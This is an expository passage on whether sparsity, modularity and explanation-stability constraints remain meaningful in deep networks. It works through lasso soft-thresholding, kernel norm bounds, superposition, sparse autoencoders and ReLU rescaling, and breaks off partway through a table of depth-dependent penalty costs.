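# Sparsity, Modularity and Explanation-Stability Constraints in Deep Networks: Which Stay Meaningful at Scale

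## Sparsity, modularity and stable explanations, and when a constraint is vacuous

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that chains many simple steps together. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that a computer sets from data. Large language models have billions of them. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how such a network arrives at its outputs, in terms a person can follow.

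Many interpretability researchers study networks after training. Others impose a structural constraint, which is a requirement on how the model is built or how it computes internally, rather than on its outputs. Common constraints are sparsity (few parts), modularity (separate parts) and explanation stability (similar explanations for similar inputs). Their benefits are easy to see in small statistical models, but a deep network can sometimes satisfy the same constraint and remain just as hard to understand. The constraint is then vacuous, which is easy to miss because the score that measures it still improves.

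### What the constraints ask for, and why

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes sparsity as a limit on the number of nonzero parameters in a model. When few enough remain, a person can examine what each one does. One model it discusses, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, estimates stroke risk with seven if-then statements that anyone can work through by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this property simulatability and links it to the common view that sparse linear models are easier to interpret than dense ones.

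Neural networks can have sparse weights, sparse activations, or both. Weight sparsity means that most connections are exactly zero, which leaves fewer to trace. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons or features are active on any one input, though the weights may still be dense. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) treats the two as separate lines of research, and evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

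Murdoch and colleagues count a model as modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making independently of the rest. Their example is a model of the risk of death from pneumonia, fitted to 14,199 patients, that adds up a separate curve for each measurement and a separate heat map for each pair of measurements. Researchers could read each curve without understanding the whole model, and they found that asthma appeared to lower the risk. Patients with asthma had in fact received more aggressive care, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have wrongly given them lower priority.

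*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition based on the wiring alone. Under this definition, a network is modular to the extent that its neurons fall into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups. The hope is again that an analyst can inspect the groups separately and then combine the findings. But strong internal wiring is only a proxy for a function that a person can name, and a group could have the wiring without such a function.

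The case for stable explanations is easiest to see at a bank. Suppose two applicants have incomes ten pounds apart and the same history, and the bank refuses both, citing debts to one and length of employment to the other. Neither could trust the reason given. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turn this intuition into a number. Let e(x) be the explanation for input x, written as a list of importance scores. Then the instability at x is

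L(x) = the largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x,

where the double bars measure the length of a list of numbers. In one of their cases an image classifier gave two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff the same label with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, while the heat maps meant to show which pixels mattered looked remarkably different.

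They also raise an objection to their own proposal. If the network itself reacts to background noise, a steady explanation may leave out part of what the network does. Someone debugging the network would want the noise included, but someone studying the underlying phenomenon would not. Stability can therefore conflict with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model's computation. Here "stability" refers to changes in the input, while Murdoch and colleagues also use it for changes in the training data and the model.

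### The working parts of a network

A layer takes a list of numbers x and computes ReLU(Wx + b). Each row of the table W belongs to one neuron, and each entry is a weight, which gives the strength of one connection. The list b holds one offset for each neuron. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input plus its offset is positive. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation.

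Current language models are mostly transformers, which add two more parts. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A normalisation layer rescales a vector to a standard size, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. It therefore cancels any overall change of scale just before it, which matters for penalties that depend on weight size.

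Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. There are two ways to add a structural constraint to this process. A penalty adds a term to the loss, and a hard constraint sets a limit that the model may not exceed:

penalty: minimise loss(θ) + λ · Ω(θ)

hard constraint: minimise loss(θ) subject to Ω(θ) ≤ ε

Here Ω measures how badly the model violates the structure, λ sets how heavily violations are penalized, and ε is the maximum violation allowed. Common choices for Ω are L0, the number of nonzero entries in a list; L1, the sum of their absolute values; and L2, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is usually squared when used as a penalty. For the list (3, 0, −4), these are 2, 7 and 5. Human readers care about L0, but ordinary training cannot use it directly because a small change to a nonzero weight leaves the count unchanged,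 so training can't tell which direction to move the weight. L1 is often used instead.

Penalties and hard constraints are not interchangeable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that in convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) problems, under mild conditions, the right penalty weight λ makes the solution of the constrained problem a solution of the penalised one too. Training a deep network is not a convex problem. Their smallest counterexample asks for the x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x while keeping sin x at or below ε, a number between 0 and 1. The answer is arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + λ sin x, which curves downward, so its minimum is always at an end of the range. With λ below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. With λ above 1 it is at 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary. No value of λ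 gives arcsin ε. Two experiments on "sparsity" can therefore test different things if one uses a penalty and the other a hard constraint.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one thing.

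In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible cause. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. The network can tolerate this if features are rarely active together.

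Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features share one number. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores h = f₁ − f₂, and the next layer reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct unless the two features are active at once, which happens with probability p². They then cancel, and h is 0. When p = 1%, this affects one input in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout recovers at most half of that variance, however rare the features are. So a feature may be present even if a linear test fails to find it.

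However, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features on perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features stay perpendicular, and reversing the rotation restores one feature per neuron. Elhage and colleagues studied small networks trained on synthetic data and were cautious about how far their findings would generalise to real networks.

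If superposition is common, neurons are the wrong units to read, and an analyst needs some way of finding the feature directions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts how AI safety researchers borrowed one from applied mathematics, where compressed sensing and dictionary learning already dealt with recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The resulting tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that someone trains to rebuild another model's activations from a small number of active features. For an activation vector x, its basic form is

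f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The encoder E turns x into a list of feature values f, usually much longer than x. Each column of the decoder D is the direction that one feature contributes to the rebuilt vector x̂, and b and c are offsets. In the loss, the squared term is the reconstruction error, and the second term is λ times the L1 norm of f, which pushes most feature values to zero. People who train SAEs of this form also have to control the length of D's columns, commonly by fixing it at one. Otherwise, training could halve the L1 term without changing x̂, by halving every feature value and doubling every column.

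A circuit is a subset of a network's features or neurons, together with their connections, that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. They usually test whether a part matters by ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero or its average and observing what the rest of the network does. If the behaviour disappears, the part mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that redundant pathways can compensate for the loss, so the part may have mattered even if the behaviour persists.

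### Three tests for a vacuous constraint

A constraint can fail to help a reader for unrelated reasons, so it needs more than one test.

1. Equal-output test: can someone lower the penalty without changing the model's outputs?
2. Any-model test: can any model, however tangled, satisfy the constraint?
3. Null-baseline test: does a random or shuffled model score as well as the trained one?

The SAE without fixed column lengths fails the equal-output test. Its penalty can fall towards zero while the same features fire on the same inputs, so the penalty's value doesn't measure sparsity. ReLU networks have a similar freedom, called rescaling symmetry, because a neuron's incoming weights can grow while its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. Lowering a penalty without changing the outputs counts against a constraint only if the reader still has just as much to inspect. Deleting a neuron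 that never fires doesn't count, because it leaves the reader with one fewer part to inspect.

Explanation stability can fail the any-model test, because a method that returns the same heat map for every image has an L(x) of exactly zero and explains nothing. Modularity can fail it too, since anyone can declare the whole network to be a single module. The remedy in both cases is to restrict what counts as a solution. Filan and colleagues fix the number of groups at twelve. For each group, they divide the weight of the connections that leave it by the total connection weight of its neurons, then add up the results. A low score therefore requires twelve groups whose connection weight is mostly internal. Explanations that map a network onto a simpler description can have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a problem of identifiability, because if several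 incompatible descriptions fit the network equally well, a good fit does not single out any of them. The extreme case is a mapping flexible enough to fit every network.

A 2009 neuroscience study illustrates the need for a null baseline. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, with no correction for the number of comparisons, identified regions as responding to human emotion. The corresponding check in machine learning is to run the same measurement on something with no learned structure. Filan and colleagues compare a trained network's score with the scores of 50 copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer, because uneven weights create some grouping by themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts sparse autoencoders among the methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. It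 lists other baselines: re-initialising a single block, rotating a representation at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. The choice matters a good deal because a partly trained network is much harder to beat than a fully random one.

Passing all three tests does not make a model understandable. It only removes three known ways for the score to mislead.

### Depth and size

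Scaling a model can mean increasing its depth, from one layer to many, or its size, from thousands of parameters to billions. The two usually happen together, but they strain a constraint in different ways.

In a one-layer linear model, each coefficient acts directly on the output, but in a deep network the effect of an early weight depends on every weight after it. Even in a network of ten neurons, a penalty on that early weight alone may therefore no longer track anything of interest.

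A model's size affects how much of it a person can read and how hard the constraint is to apply. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so a shallow model isn't necessarily transparent. If 99.9% of the weights in a billion-weight network are exactly zero, the connection count keeps its usual meaning, but a million connections are left to inspect. A constraint can therefore stay meaningful as depth increases but leave too much to inspect in a large network. A constraint can also keep its meaning in a linear model with a million inputs but lose it when a second layer is added.

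### Kinds of evidence

A proof covers every network that satisfies its assumptions, whatever its size, and only a proof can rule out a possibility altogether. Many of the relevant proofs are existence results, which may show that a network with the same outputs and a lower penalty exists without showing that training would find it. The assumptions also need checking against real architectures, since a result for plain ReLU layers may change when normalisation layers are added.

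Training experiments show what happens when a network is trained under a constraint, including any loss of accuracy. If they include a matched unconstrained network for comparison, researchers can attribute a difference to the constraint. But each experiment covers only particular tasks and model sizes, and the models are usually small because every condition needs its own training run. The experiments also require a measure of understandability, which can be vacuous just as the constraint can.

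Measurements on trained models can be applied to the systems people use. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, contrast this after-the-fact analysis with structure that designers build into the model, and observe that an SAE only approximates the model's activations. Some types of measurement support stronger claims than others. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, the activations contain some information about the feature. At higher levels, substituting the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour, and intervening on the feature changes that behaviour through the claimed pathway. At the highest level, the account correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence at one level does not automatically establish the next, and a reconstruction can score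 highly even when the account of the computation is wrong.

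## Why these penalties have a fixed meaning in linear and kernel models

*The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) traces sparse linear models back to at least the 1960s. In these models, and in the kernel models that extend them from straight lines to curves, one can work out by hand what a penalty does to the fitted model. The calculations also show which conditions the penalty's meaning depends on.

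### Sparsity: the lasso

A linear model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs. Let y be the list of observed outcomes, X a table with one row per observation and one column per input, and β the list of coefficients. The predictions are Xβ, and ordinary least squares picks the β that minimises the squared error ‖y − Xβ‖².

Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted to combine the strengths of two older methods. Subset selection keeps the best few inputs and drops the rest, which gives a readable model, but a small change in the data can change which inputs it keeps. Ridge regression adds a squared L2 penalty and is steadier, but it leaves every coefficient nonzero. The lasso uses the L1 norm instead:

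minimise ½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Its effect is easiest to see when the columns of X are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. Multiplying out the squared error then gives

½‖y − Xβ‖² = ½ Σⱼ (βⱼ − zⱼ)² + a constant,

where zⱼ is the coefficient that least squares would give to input j. The problem splits into a separate one for each coefficient, which is to find the b that minimises ½(b − z)² + λ|b|. If the best b is positive, the slope b − z + λ must be zero there, so b = z − λ, which requires z > λ. If it is negative, the same argument gives b = z + λ and requires z < −λ. When z lies between −λ and λ, neither case is possible and the minimum is at exactly zero. Statisticians call the resulting rule soft-thresholding:

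βⱼ = sign(zⱼ) · max(|zⱼ| − λ, 0)

Suppose the least-squares coefficients are 3, 0.8 and −0.2, and λ is 0.5. The lasso coefficients are 2.5, 0.3 and 0. Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, give the matching rules for the other two penalties, which produce quite different models from the same data:

| Penalty | Rule for each coefficient z | 3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
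| λ × L0 | keep z if its size exceeds √(2λ), otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| λ × L1 (lasso) | move z towards 0 by λ, stopping at 0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| λ × squared L2 (ridge) | divide z by 1 + 2λ | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Each coefficient belongs to one observed input. The zero in the lasso row therefore means that the model does not use the third input, so changing it while holding the others fixed never changes the prediction. In his own example, Robert Tibshirani used eight clinical measurements to predict the level of prostate-specific antigen in men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The lasso kept three measurements (cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles), and subset selection kept the same three. A doctor can ignore the other five when checking how the model reached a prediction.

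Tibshirani and Wasserman also explain why L1 is the usual choice. Among penalties that sum |βⱼ|ᵖ, only L1 (p = 1) both produces exact zeros and keeps the problem convex, because exact zeros require p ≤ 1 and convexity requires p ≥ 1.

The lasso's drawback is that it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. *L-PASSO* (2026) points out that with orthonormal inputs this bias is the same constant for every kept coefficient, however large. The paper's logarithmic penalty has a bias that fades as the coefficient grows, but the problem can then have two equally good solutions, one with a zero and one without. Thompson and colleagues instead blend the lasso's coefficients with an unpenalised fit to the inputs it selected. Without such a correction, the size of a lasso coefficient understates the input's effect in the orthonormal case, though a zero still means that the model doesn't use that input.

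### Modularity: switching off whole functions

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ). The pneumonia model described earlier has this form, with extra terms for pairs of measurements. Each module is a function of a named input, and anyone can plot it. Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, added a penalty that removes whole curves:

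minimise ½ E(Y − Σⱼ fⱼ(Xⱼ))² + λ Σⱼ √(E fⱼ(Xⱼ)²)

Here E is the average over the population. Each curve averages zero, so the square root measures the typical size of that curve's contribution to the prediction.

The solution is soft-thresholding again, applied to a function instead of a number. Let Pⱼ be the best prediction, from input j alone, of whatever the other curves leave unexplained, and let ‖Pⱼ‖ be its typical size. Then

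fⱼ = max(1 − λ/‖Pⱼ‖, 0) · Pⱼ

With λ at 0.5, a curve of size 2 keeps its shape and loses a quarter of its height, while a curve of size 0.4 disappears. The fitting algorithm applies this rule to one input at a time and cycles through the inputs until the curves stop changing. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the method finds exactly the right set of curves with probability approaching one as the data grow, even if the number of inputs grows much faster than the number of observations. Their simulations with four relevant inputs among 128 or 256 suggested a threshold in sample size, like the one known for the lasso.

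The group lasso does the same for linear models in which several columns belong together, such as the yes-or-no columns that encode a person's region. It replaces λ‖β‖₁ with λ Σⱼ √dⱼ ‖βⱼ‖, where βⱼ holds the coefficients of group j, dⱼ is their number and ‖βⱼ‖ is their L2 norm. Because the norm is not squared, it has a sharp point where all the coefficients in a group are zero, which is why they drop out together, as Thompson and colleagues explain. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the columns are orthonormal. The group lasso sets a pair with least-squares coefficients 0.6 and 0.2 to zero, although the ordinary lasso would keep the first at 0.1. It shrinks a pair with coefficients 3 and 0.2 to roughly 2.29 and 0.15, although the ordinary lasso would drop the second.

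Multiple kernel learning extends the idea to kernel models. A kernel k(x, x′) is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel model predicts with a weighted sum of these scores, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The square of the model's norm ‖f‖ is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that this norm becomes large when the function takes large values or is not smooth. In multiple kernel learning, each module fₘ has its own kernel, which can use its own named inputs, and the penalty is λ Σₘ ‖fₘ‖. Whole modules drop out because the norms are again unsquared. Ravikumar and colleagues compare their sparse additive models with COSSO, an earlier method by Lin and Zhang that penalises the sum of kernel norms with one module per input. COSSO uses a single penalty to control both the smoothness of the curves and the number that remain,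 whereas sparse additive models let the analyst set these separately.

### Stability: one norm limits the slope and the curvature

A linear model's explanation is its coefficient vector β, which is the same at every input. The instability L(x) defined by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is therefore exactly zero. Unlike a constant heat map, which also scores zero, β accurately describes the model, because the output responds to each feature in the same way everywhere.

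Explanations can vary from one input to another even when each is a sparse linear model. Thompson and colleagues modelled Beijing house prices with a neural network that takes a property's longitude and latitude and outputs the coefficients of a sparse linear model. Throughout inner Beijing, where older buildings typically lack a lift, having one makes no difference to the price, and being on a higher floor lowers it. Farther out, the floor mostly stops mattering. Each local model is easy to read, but because the explanation changes with location, a reader also needs to know how quickly it changes.

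Kernel models have explanations that vary too, but their norm limits the speed. Write k(·, x) for the function that scores every point's similarity to x. The space of kernel models has an inner product, a generalised dot product, for which f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. Subtracting the same expression for x′ gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x′)

d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)

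The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which bounds an inner product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Here d is the kernel distance, which is small when the kernel scores x and x′ as similar. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives this proof and treats the result as folklore. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes the norm as a kind of Lipschitz constant, a cap on how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input.

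The Gaussian kernel of width s turns this into a limit in ordinary distance. Its formula is k(x, x′) = exp(−r²/(2s²)), where r = ‖x − x′‖, so

d(x, x′)² = 2 − 2·exp(−r²/(2s²)) ≤ r²/s²,

because 1 − e⁻ᵘ is never more than u. It follows that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · r/s, and the slope is at most ‖f‖/s. Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, derive exact constants for a broad family of kernels and confirm that 1/s is the smallest constant that works for the Gaussian.

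The curvature limit follows in the same way. Pick any direction. The second derivative of f at x in that direction equals ⟨f, h⟩, where h is the second derivative of k(·, x) as x moves in that direction. Cauchy–Schwarz limits it to ‖f‖ · ‖h‖. To find ‖h‖², differentiate k(x, x′) twice in each of its two arguments and then set x′ = x. For the Gaussian kernel this is the fourth derivative of exp(−t²/(2s²)) at t = 0. The series for that function begins 1 − t²/(2s²) + t⁴/(8s⁴), so the fourth derivative is 24/(8s⁴) = 3/s⁴, and

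curvature ≤ √3 · ‖f‖/s²

If the explanation at x is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input, then L(x) cannot exceed this number. With ‖f‖ = 2 and s = 1, the slope is at most 2 and the gradient changes by at most about 3.46 per unit of distance. Widening the kernel to s = 4 with the same norm lowers these limits to 0.5 and about 0.22. Penalising ‖f‖ therefore limits both how strongly the model reacts to its inputs and how quickly its explanations change. However, a function that changes slowly can still have a large norm if its values are large.

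Not every kernel gives such a limit. Reverdi and colleagues use the Wiener kernel, min(x, x′) on the interval from 0 to 1, as a counterexample. Its kernel distance is √|x − x′|, so two points 0.0001 apart are 0.01 apart in kernel distance, a hundred times farther. The function x^(3/4) has a norm of only about 1.06 under this kernel, yet its slope grows without limit near zero. Because the kernel never changes faster than its inputs, the example illustrates Fiedler's warning that a well-behaved kernel does not guarantee well-behaved functions.

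### What keeps the meaning fixed

All of these results need inputs that already mean something. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) give generalised linear models, which include ordinary linear regression, four stars out of four for linearity and smoothness. They give three for sparsity, because it is easy to impose but not automatic. These ratings are their own judgements and are not based on a user study. They also say the features themselves must be interpretable, since a reader learns very little from a zero coefficient on an unnamed quantity. A sparse linear layer on top of a deep network's learned features has the same problem.

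Convexity matters because any minimum is as good as any other, regardless of which training algorithm reaches it. For the lasso, Tibshirani and Wasserman confirm that penalties and hard constraints give the same solutions, unlike in the cos x example. With L0, some best subsets of a given size do not solve the penalised problem for any λ.

The penalty must also apply to the function itself rather than to one of many ways of writing it. If no column of X is a linear combination of the others, each set of predictions corresponds to exactly one β, so lowering ‖β‖₁ always changes the predictions. The kernel norm has this property by construction. Reverdi and colleagues describe a kernel model as a weighted mixture of features, where many different weightings may produce the same function. The norm is the size of the smallest such weighting, so writing the same function with different weights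 cannot reduce it.

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, show how easily a penalty can lose its fixed meaning. They build an additive model in which small neural networks compute the curves, and discuss an earlier version that writes each curve as βⱼhⱼ and applies an L1 penalty only to the βⱼ. This version has the same problem as an SAE without fixed column lengths, because halving βⱼ and doubling hⱼ lowers the penalty without changing the curve. They prevent this by fixing the typical size of hⱼ at one, so that |βⱼ| equals the size of the whole curve. The penalty then has the same form as the one in sparse additive models.

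Their model also lets each module read a learned mixture of inputs, which creates a further ambiguity. The function x₁ can come from one module that reads x₁, or from two modules that read (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and multiply them by 1/√2, because the x₂ terms cancel when the modules are added. Requiring the mixtures to be perpendicular does not rule out either version, since both meet that requirement. Yang and colleagues' proof that the modules are unique therefore assumes that at most one module is a straight-line function. This ambiguity does not arise when each module reads a different named input, because the modules cannot mix inputs.

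Some neural networks meet these conditions. Reverdi and colleagues analyse infinitely wide two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights, which makes the network a kernel model. For ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights of standard deviation γ and symmetrically distributed offsets, the slope of f is at most γ‖f‖/√2. If training also changed the first layer, the kernel would change with it, and the norm would no longer be a fixed measure.

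### Limits that exist even here

The lasso depends on the units of its inputs. Suppose the third input in the earlier example, with a coefficient of −0.2, is a length in metres. Recording it in centimetres multiplies the values in its column by 100 and divides its least-squares coefficient by 100, to −0.002. The threshold for that coefficient falls by a factor of 10,000, to 0.00005. The lasso dropped the input when it was in metres, but now keeps it with a coefficient of −0.00195 per centimetre. *On the design-dependent suboptimality of the Lasso* (2024) contains the general version of this calculation, in which columns of different scales face different thresholds. The usual remedy, which Robert Tibshirani built into his definition of the lasso, is to standardise every input to mean zero and variance one. Each coefficient then gives the effect of a typical variation in its input within the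 dataset. Kernel models also depend on units, because the units affect which points count as close.

A second problem arises when two columns are identical. Only the sum of their coefficients affects the predictions. If that sum is 2.5 in a lasso solution, the pairs (2.5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1, 1.5) are all solutions, because they have the same squared error and the same L1 norm. Ryan Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives an example with five observations and ten inputs in which two algorithms solved the same lasso problem, but one gave the fourth input a coefficient of 0.497 and the other gave it zero.

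He also proves that all solutions make the same predictions on the data and have the same L1 norm, and that no two solutions give the same input coefficients of opposite sign. If the input values come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, even with more inputs than observations. Ties therefore arise mainly with inputs that are discrete, such as yes-or-no answers, or that were processed after collection. For those cases he shows how to compute the lowest and highest value each coefficient takes across all solutions, so an analyst can identify the inputs that every solution uses. Adding a small squared L2 penalty breaks the tie by splitting the weight equally between the two columns, but then neither coefficient is zero.

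When inputs are highly but not perfectly correlated, the lasso usually has a unique solution, but it tends to keep one of them and drop the rest. A zero coefficient still means that the model does not use the input, though the input may be related to the outcome.

The lasso can select the wrong inputs when inputs are correlated. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, standardised inputs, and a third input equals (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which has the same variance. The true outcome is x₁ + x₂. A model that uses the two true inputs has an L1 norm of 2, while a model that uses only the third makes identical predictions with a norm of about 1.41. The lasso therefore selects the third input and gives both true inputs a coefficient of zero. The lower penalty still corresponds to a model with fewer inputs, so the constraint has meaning even though it fails to identify the inputs that generated the data.

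Tibshirani and Wasserman list conditions that rule such cases out. When each irrelevant input is predicted from the relevant ones by least squares, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to less than one by a fixed margin. In the example, they sum to 1.41. The relevant inputs must also not be close to redundant among themselves, and the smallest true coefficient must exceed a threshold that grows with λ. If all of these conditions hold and λ is chosen well, the probability of finding exactly the right inputs approaches one. Tibshirani and Wasserman find these assumptions less believable than an earlier condition in the same notes, which they already consider unlikely to hold in any real problem. An analyst also cannot check the conditions directly, because they depend on the set of relevant inputs that the lasso is supposed to find.

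Finally, a correct and unique answer may still be unreadable. In Lipton's account, models lose simulatability when they have too many inputs, and lose decomposability, an intuitive meaning for each part, when their inputs are heavily engineered. A linear model on thousands of engineered features has both problems, even though its zeros keep their fixed meaning. Coefficients can also mislead in models with only a few plain inputs. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. He also notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which can work from raw or lightly processed features.

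## Proofs that a deep network can lower a penalty without changing its outputs

Unlike a linear model with no redundant inputs, a deep network can compute the same function with infinitely many sets of weights, and a penalty usually takes a different value on each. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, therefore study the representation cost of a function f, which is the lowest penalty among all the weights that compute it:

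R(f) = the lowest value of Ω(θ) over all θ whose network computes f

Let R(f) be the greatest lower bound of the penalty Ω(θ) over all weights θ that compute the function f. This bound may not be a minimum, because some penalties approach their lowest value without reaching it. Minimising loss + λΩ(θ) over weights gives the same lowest value as minimising loss + λR(f) over functions, so R describes the penalty's effect on the trained function. If R is zero for every function the network can compute, the penalty is vacuous. If R measures something other than what Ω appears to measure, the penalty still constrains the network, but its meaning has changed.

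### Rescaling one ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron with one input and one output computes v·ReLU(wx + b). For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), because multiplying by a positive number does not change the sign of z. It follows that

(v/c) · ReLU(cwx + cb) = v · ReLU(wx + b)

If w = 8, b = −8 and v = 0.5, choosing c = ¼ changes them to w = 2, b = −2 and v = 2. Both versions give the same output for every x, including zero up to x = 1 and 8 at x = 3. The L1 norm of w and v falls from 8.5 to 4, and their squared L2 norm falls from 64.25 to 8. The network is no easier to inspect, because it still has one neuron with two connections.

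Rescaling can lower the L1 and squared L2 penalties only to a limit, because shrinking one weight enlarges the other. If |wv| is fixed at p, then |w| + |v| is at least 2√p and w² + v² is at least 2p, and both reach their minimum when |w| = |v|. For a neuron with many connections, with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v, multiplying w by c and dividing v by c gives a squared L2 penalty of c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c². This is lowest at c² = ‖v‖/‖w‖, where it equals 2‖w‖‖v‖.

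The neural balance theorem in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) states that in any network that minimises the loss plus an L2 penalty on its weights, each ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. The theorem holds for any architecture around the neuron and for other activation functions that scale in the same way, such as the leaky ReLU. It assumes that the penalty excludes biases.

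### An L2 penalty that acts like a lasso

An L2 penalty on network weights usually goes by the name of weight decay. In a two-layer network with half the squared L2 norm as its penalty, balancing every neuron gives

½ Σₖ (‖wₖ‖² + ‖vₖ‖²) → Σₖ ‖wₖ‖‖vₖ‖

If every neuron's incoming weight vector has length one, this is Σₖ ‖vₖ‖, the group lasso with one group per neuron. So a penalty that never removes an input from a linear model can remove whole neurons from a network.

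In the earlier example, the least-squares coefficients were 3, 0.8 and −0.2, and a penalty of λ times the squared L2 norm, with λ = 0.5, shrank them to 1.5, 0.4 and −0.1. If we instead write each coefficient as a product of two weights, βⱼ = wⱼvⱼ, and apply the same penalty to the weights, the model can still make exactly the same predictions, but the lowest penalty for each coefficient becomes 2λ|βⱼ|. This is a lasso penalty with a threshold of 1, so the coefficients become 2, 0 and 0.

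Parhi and Nowak also show that, for networks with a single input, the balanced penalty Σₖ |wₖ||vₖ| is the total change in the function's slope along the line, provided that no two neurons switch on at the same point. Each neuron changes the slope by |w||v| at the point where it switches on. The neuron above, for example, changes the slope from 0 to 4 at x = 1. If the network also has an unpenalised straight-line term, at least one of the best fits under this penalty has fewer neurons than data points.

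However, networks with different numbers of neurons can have the same total slope change. If we replace the neuron with two copies that each have half the outgoing weight, and then balance them, each copy has a product of 2 and a squared L2 norm of 4. The total squared norm is still 8, but the reader now has two neurons to inspect. The L1 penalty distinguishes the two cases because it rises from 4 to about 5.66.

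Training may also miss the sparse solutions, since *PathProx* (2022) observes that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces them. Each step of weight decay shrinks a weight by a fraction of its size, which brings it close to zero but not to zero. The theorem describes the minimum of the training problem, and a network trained in the usual way may have few exact zeros or none. The paper's method instead penalizes the product ‖w‖‖v‖ and uses proximal steps, a family of updates that includes soft-thresholding and can produce exact zeros.

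### What depth does to L1 and L2

Suppose a signal passes through a chain of L weights whose product is b. The average of several non-negative numbers is never less than their geometric mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal. Applying this to the squares of the weights, and then to their absolute values, gives

lowest value of w₁² + … + w_L² = L·|b|^(2/L)

lowest value of |w₁| + … + |w_L| = L·|b|^(1/L)

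The table gives these costs divided by L, for a strong chain with b = 4 and a weak one with b = 0.25.

| Depth L | L2, b = 4 | L2, b = 0.25 | L1, b = 4 | L1, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
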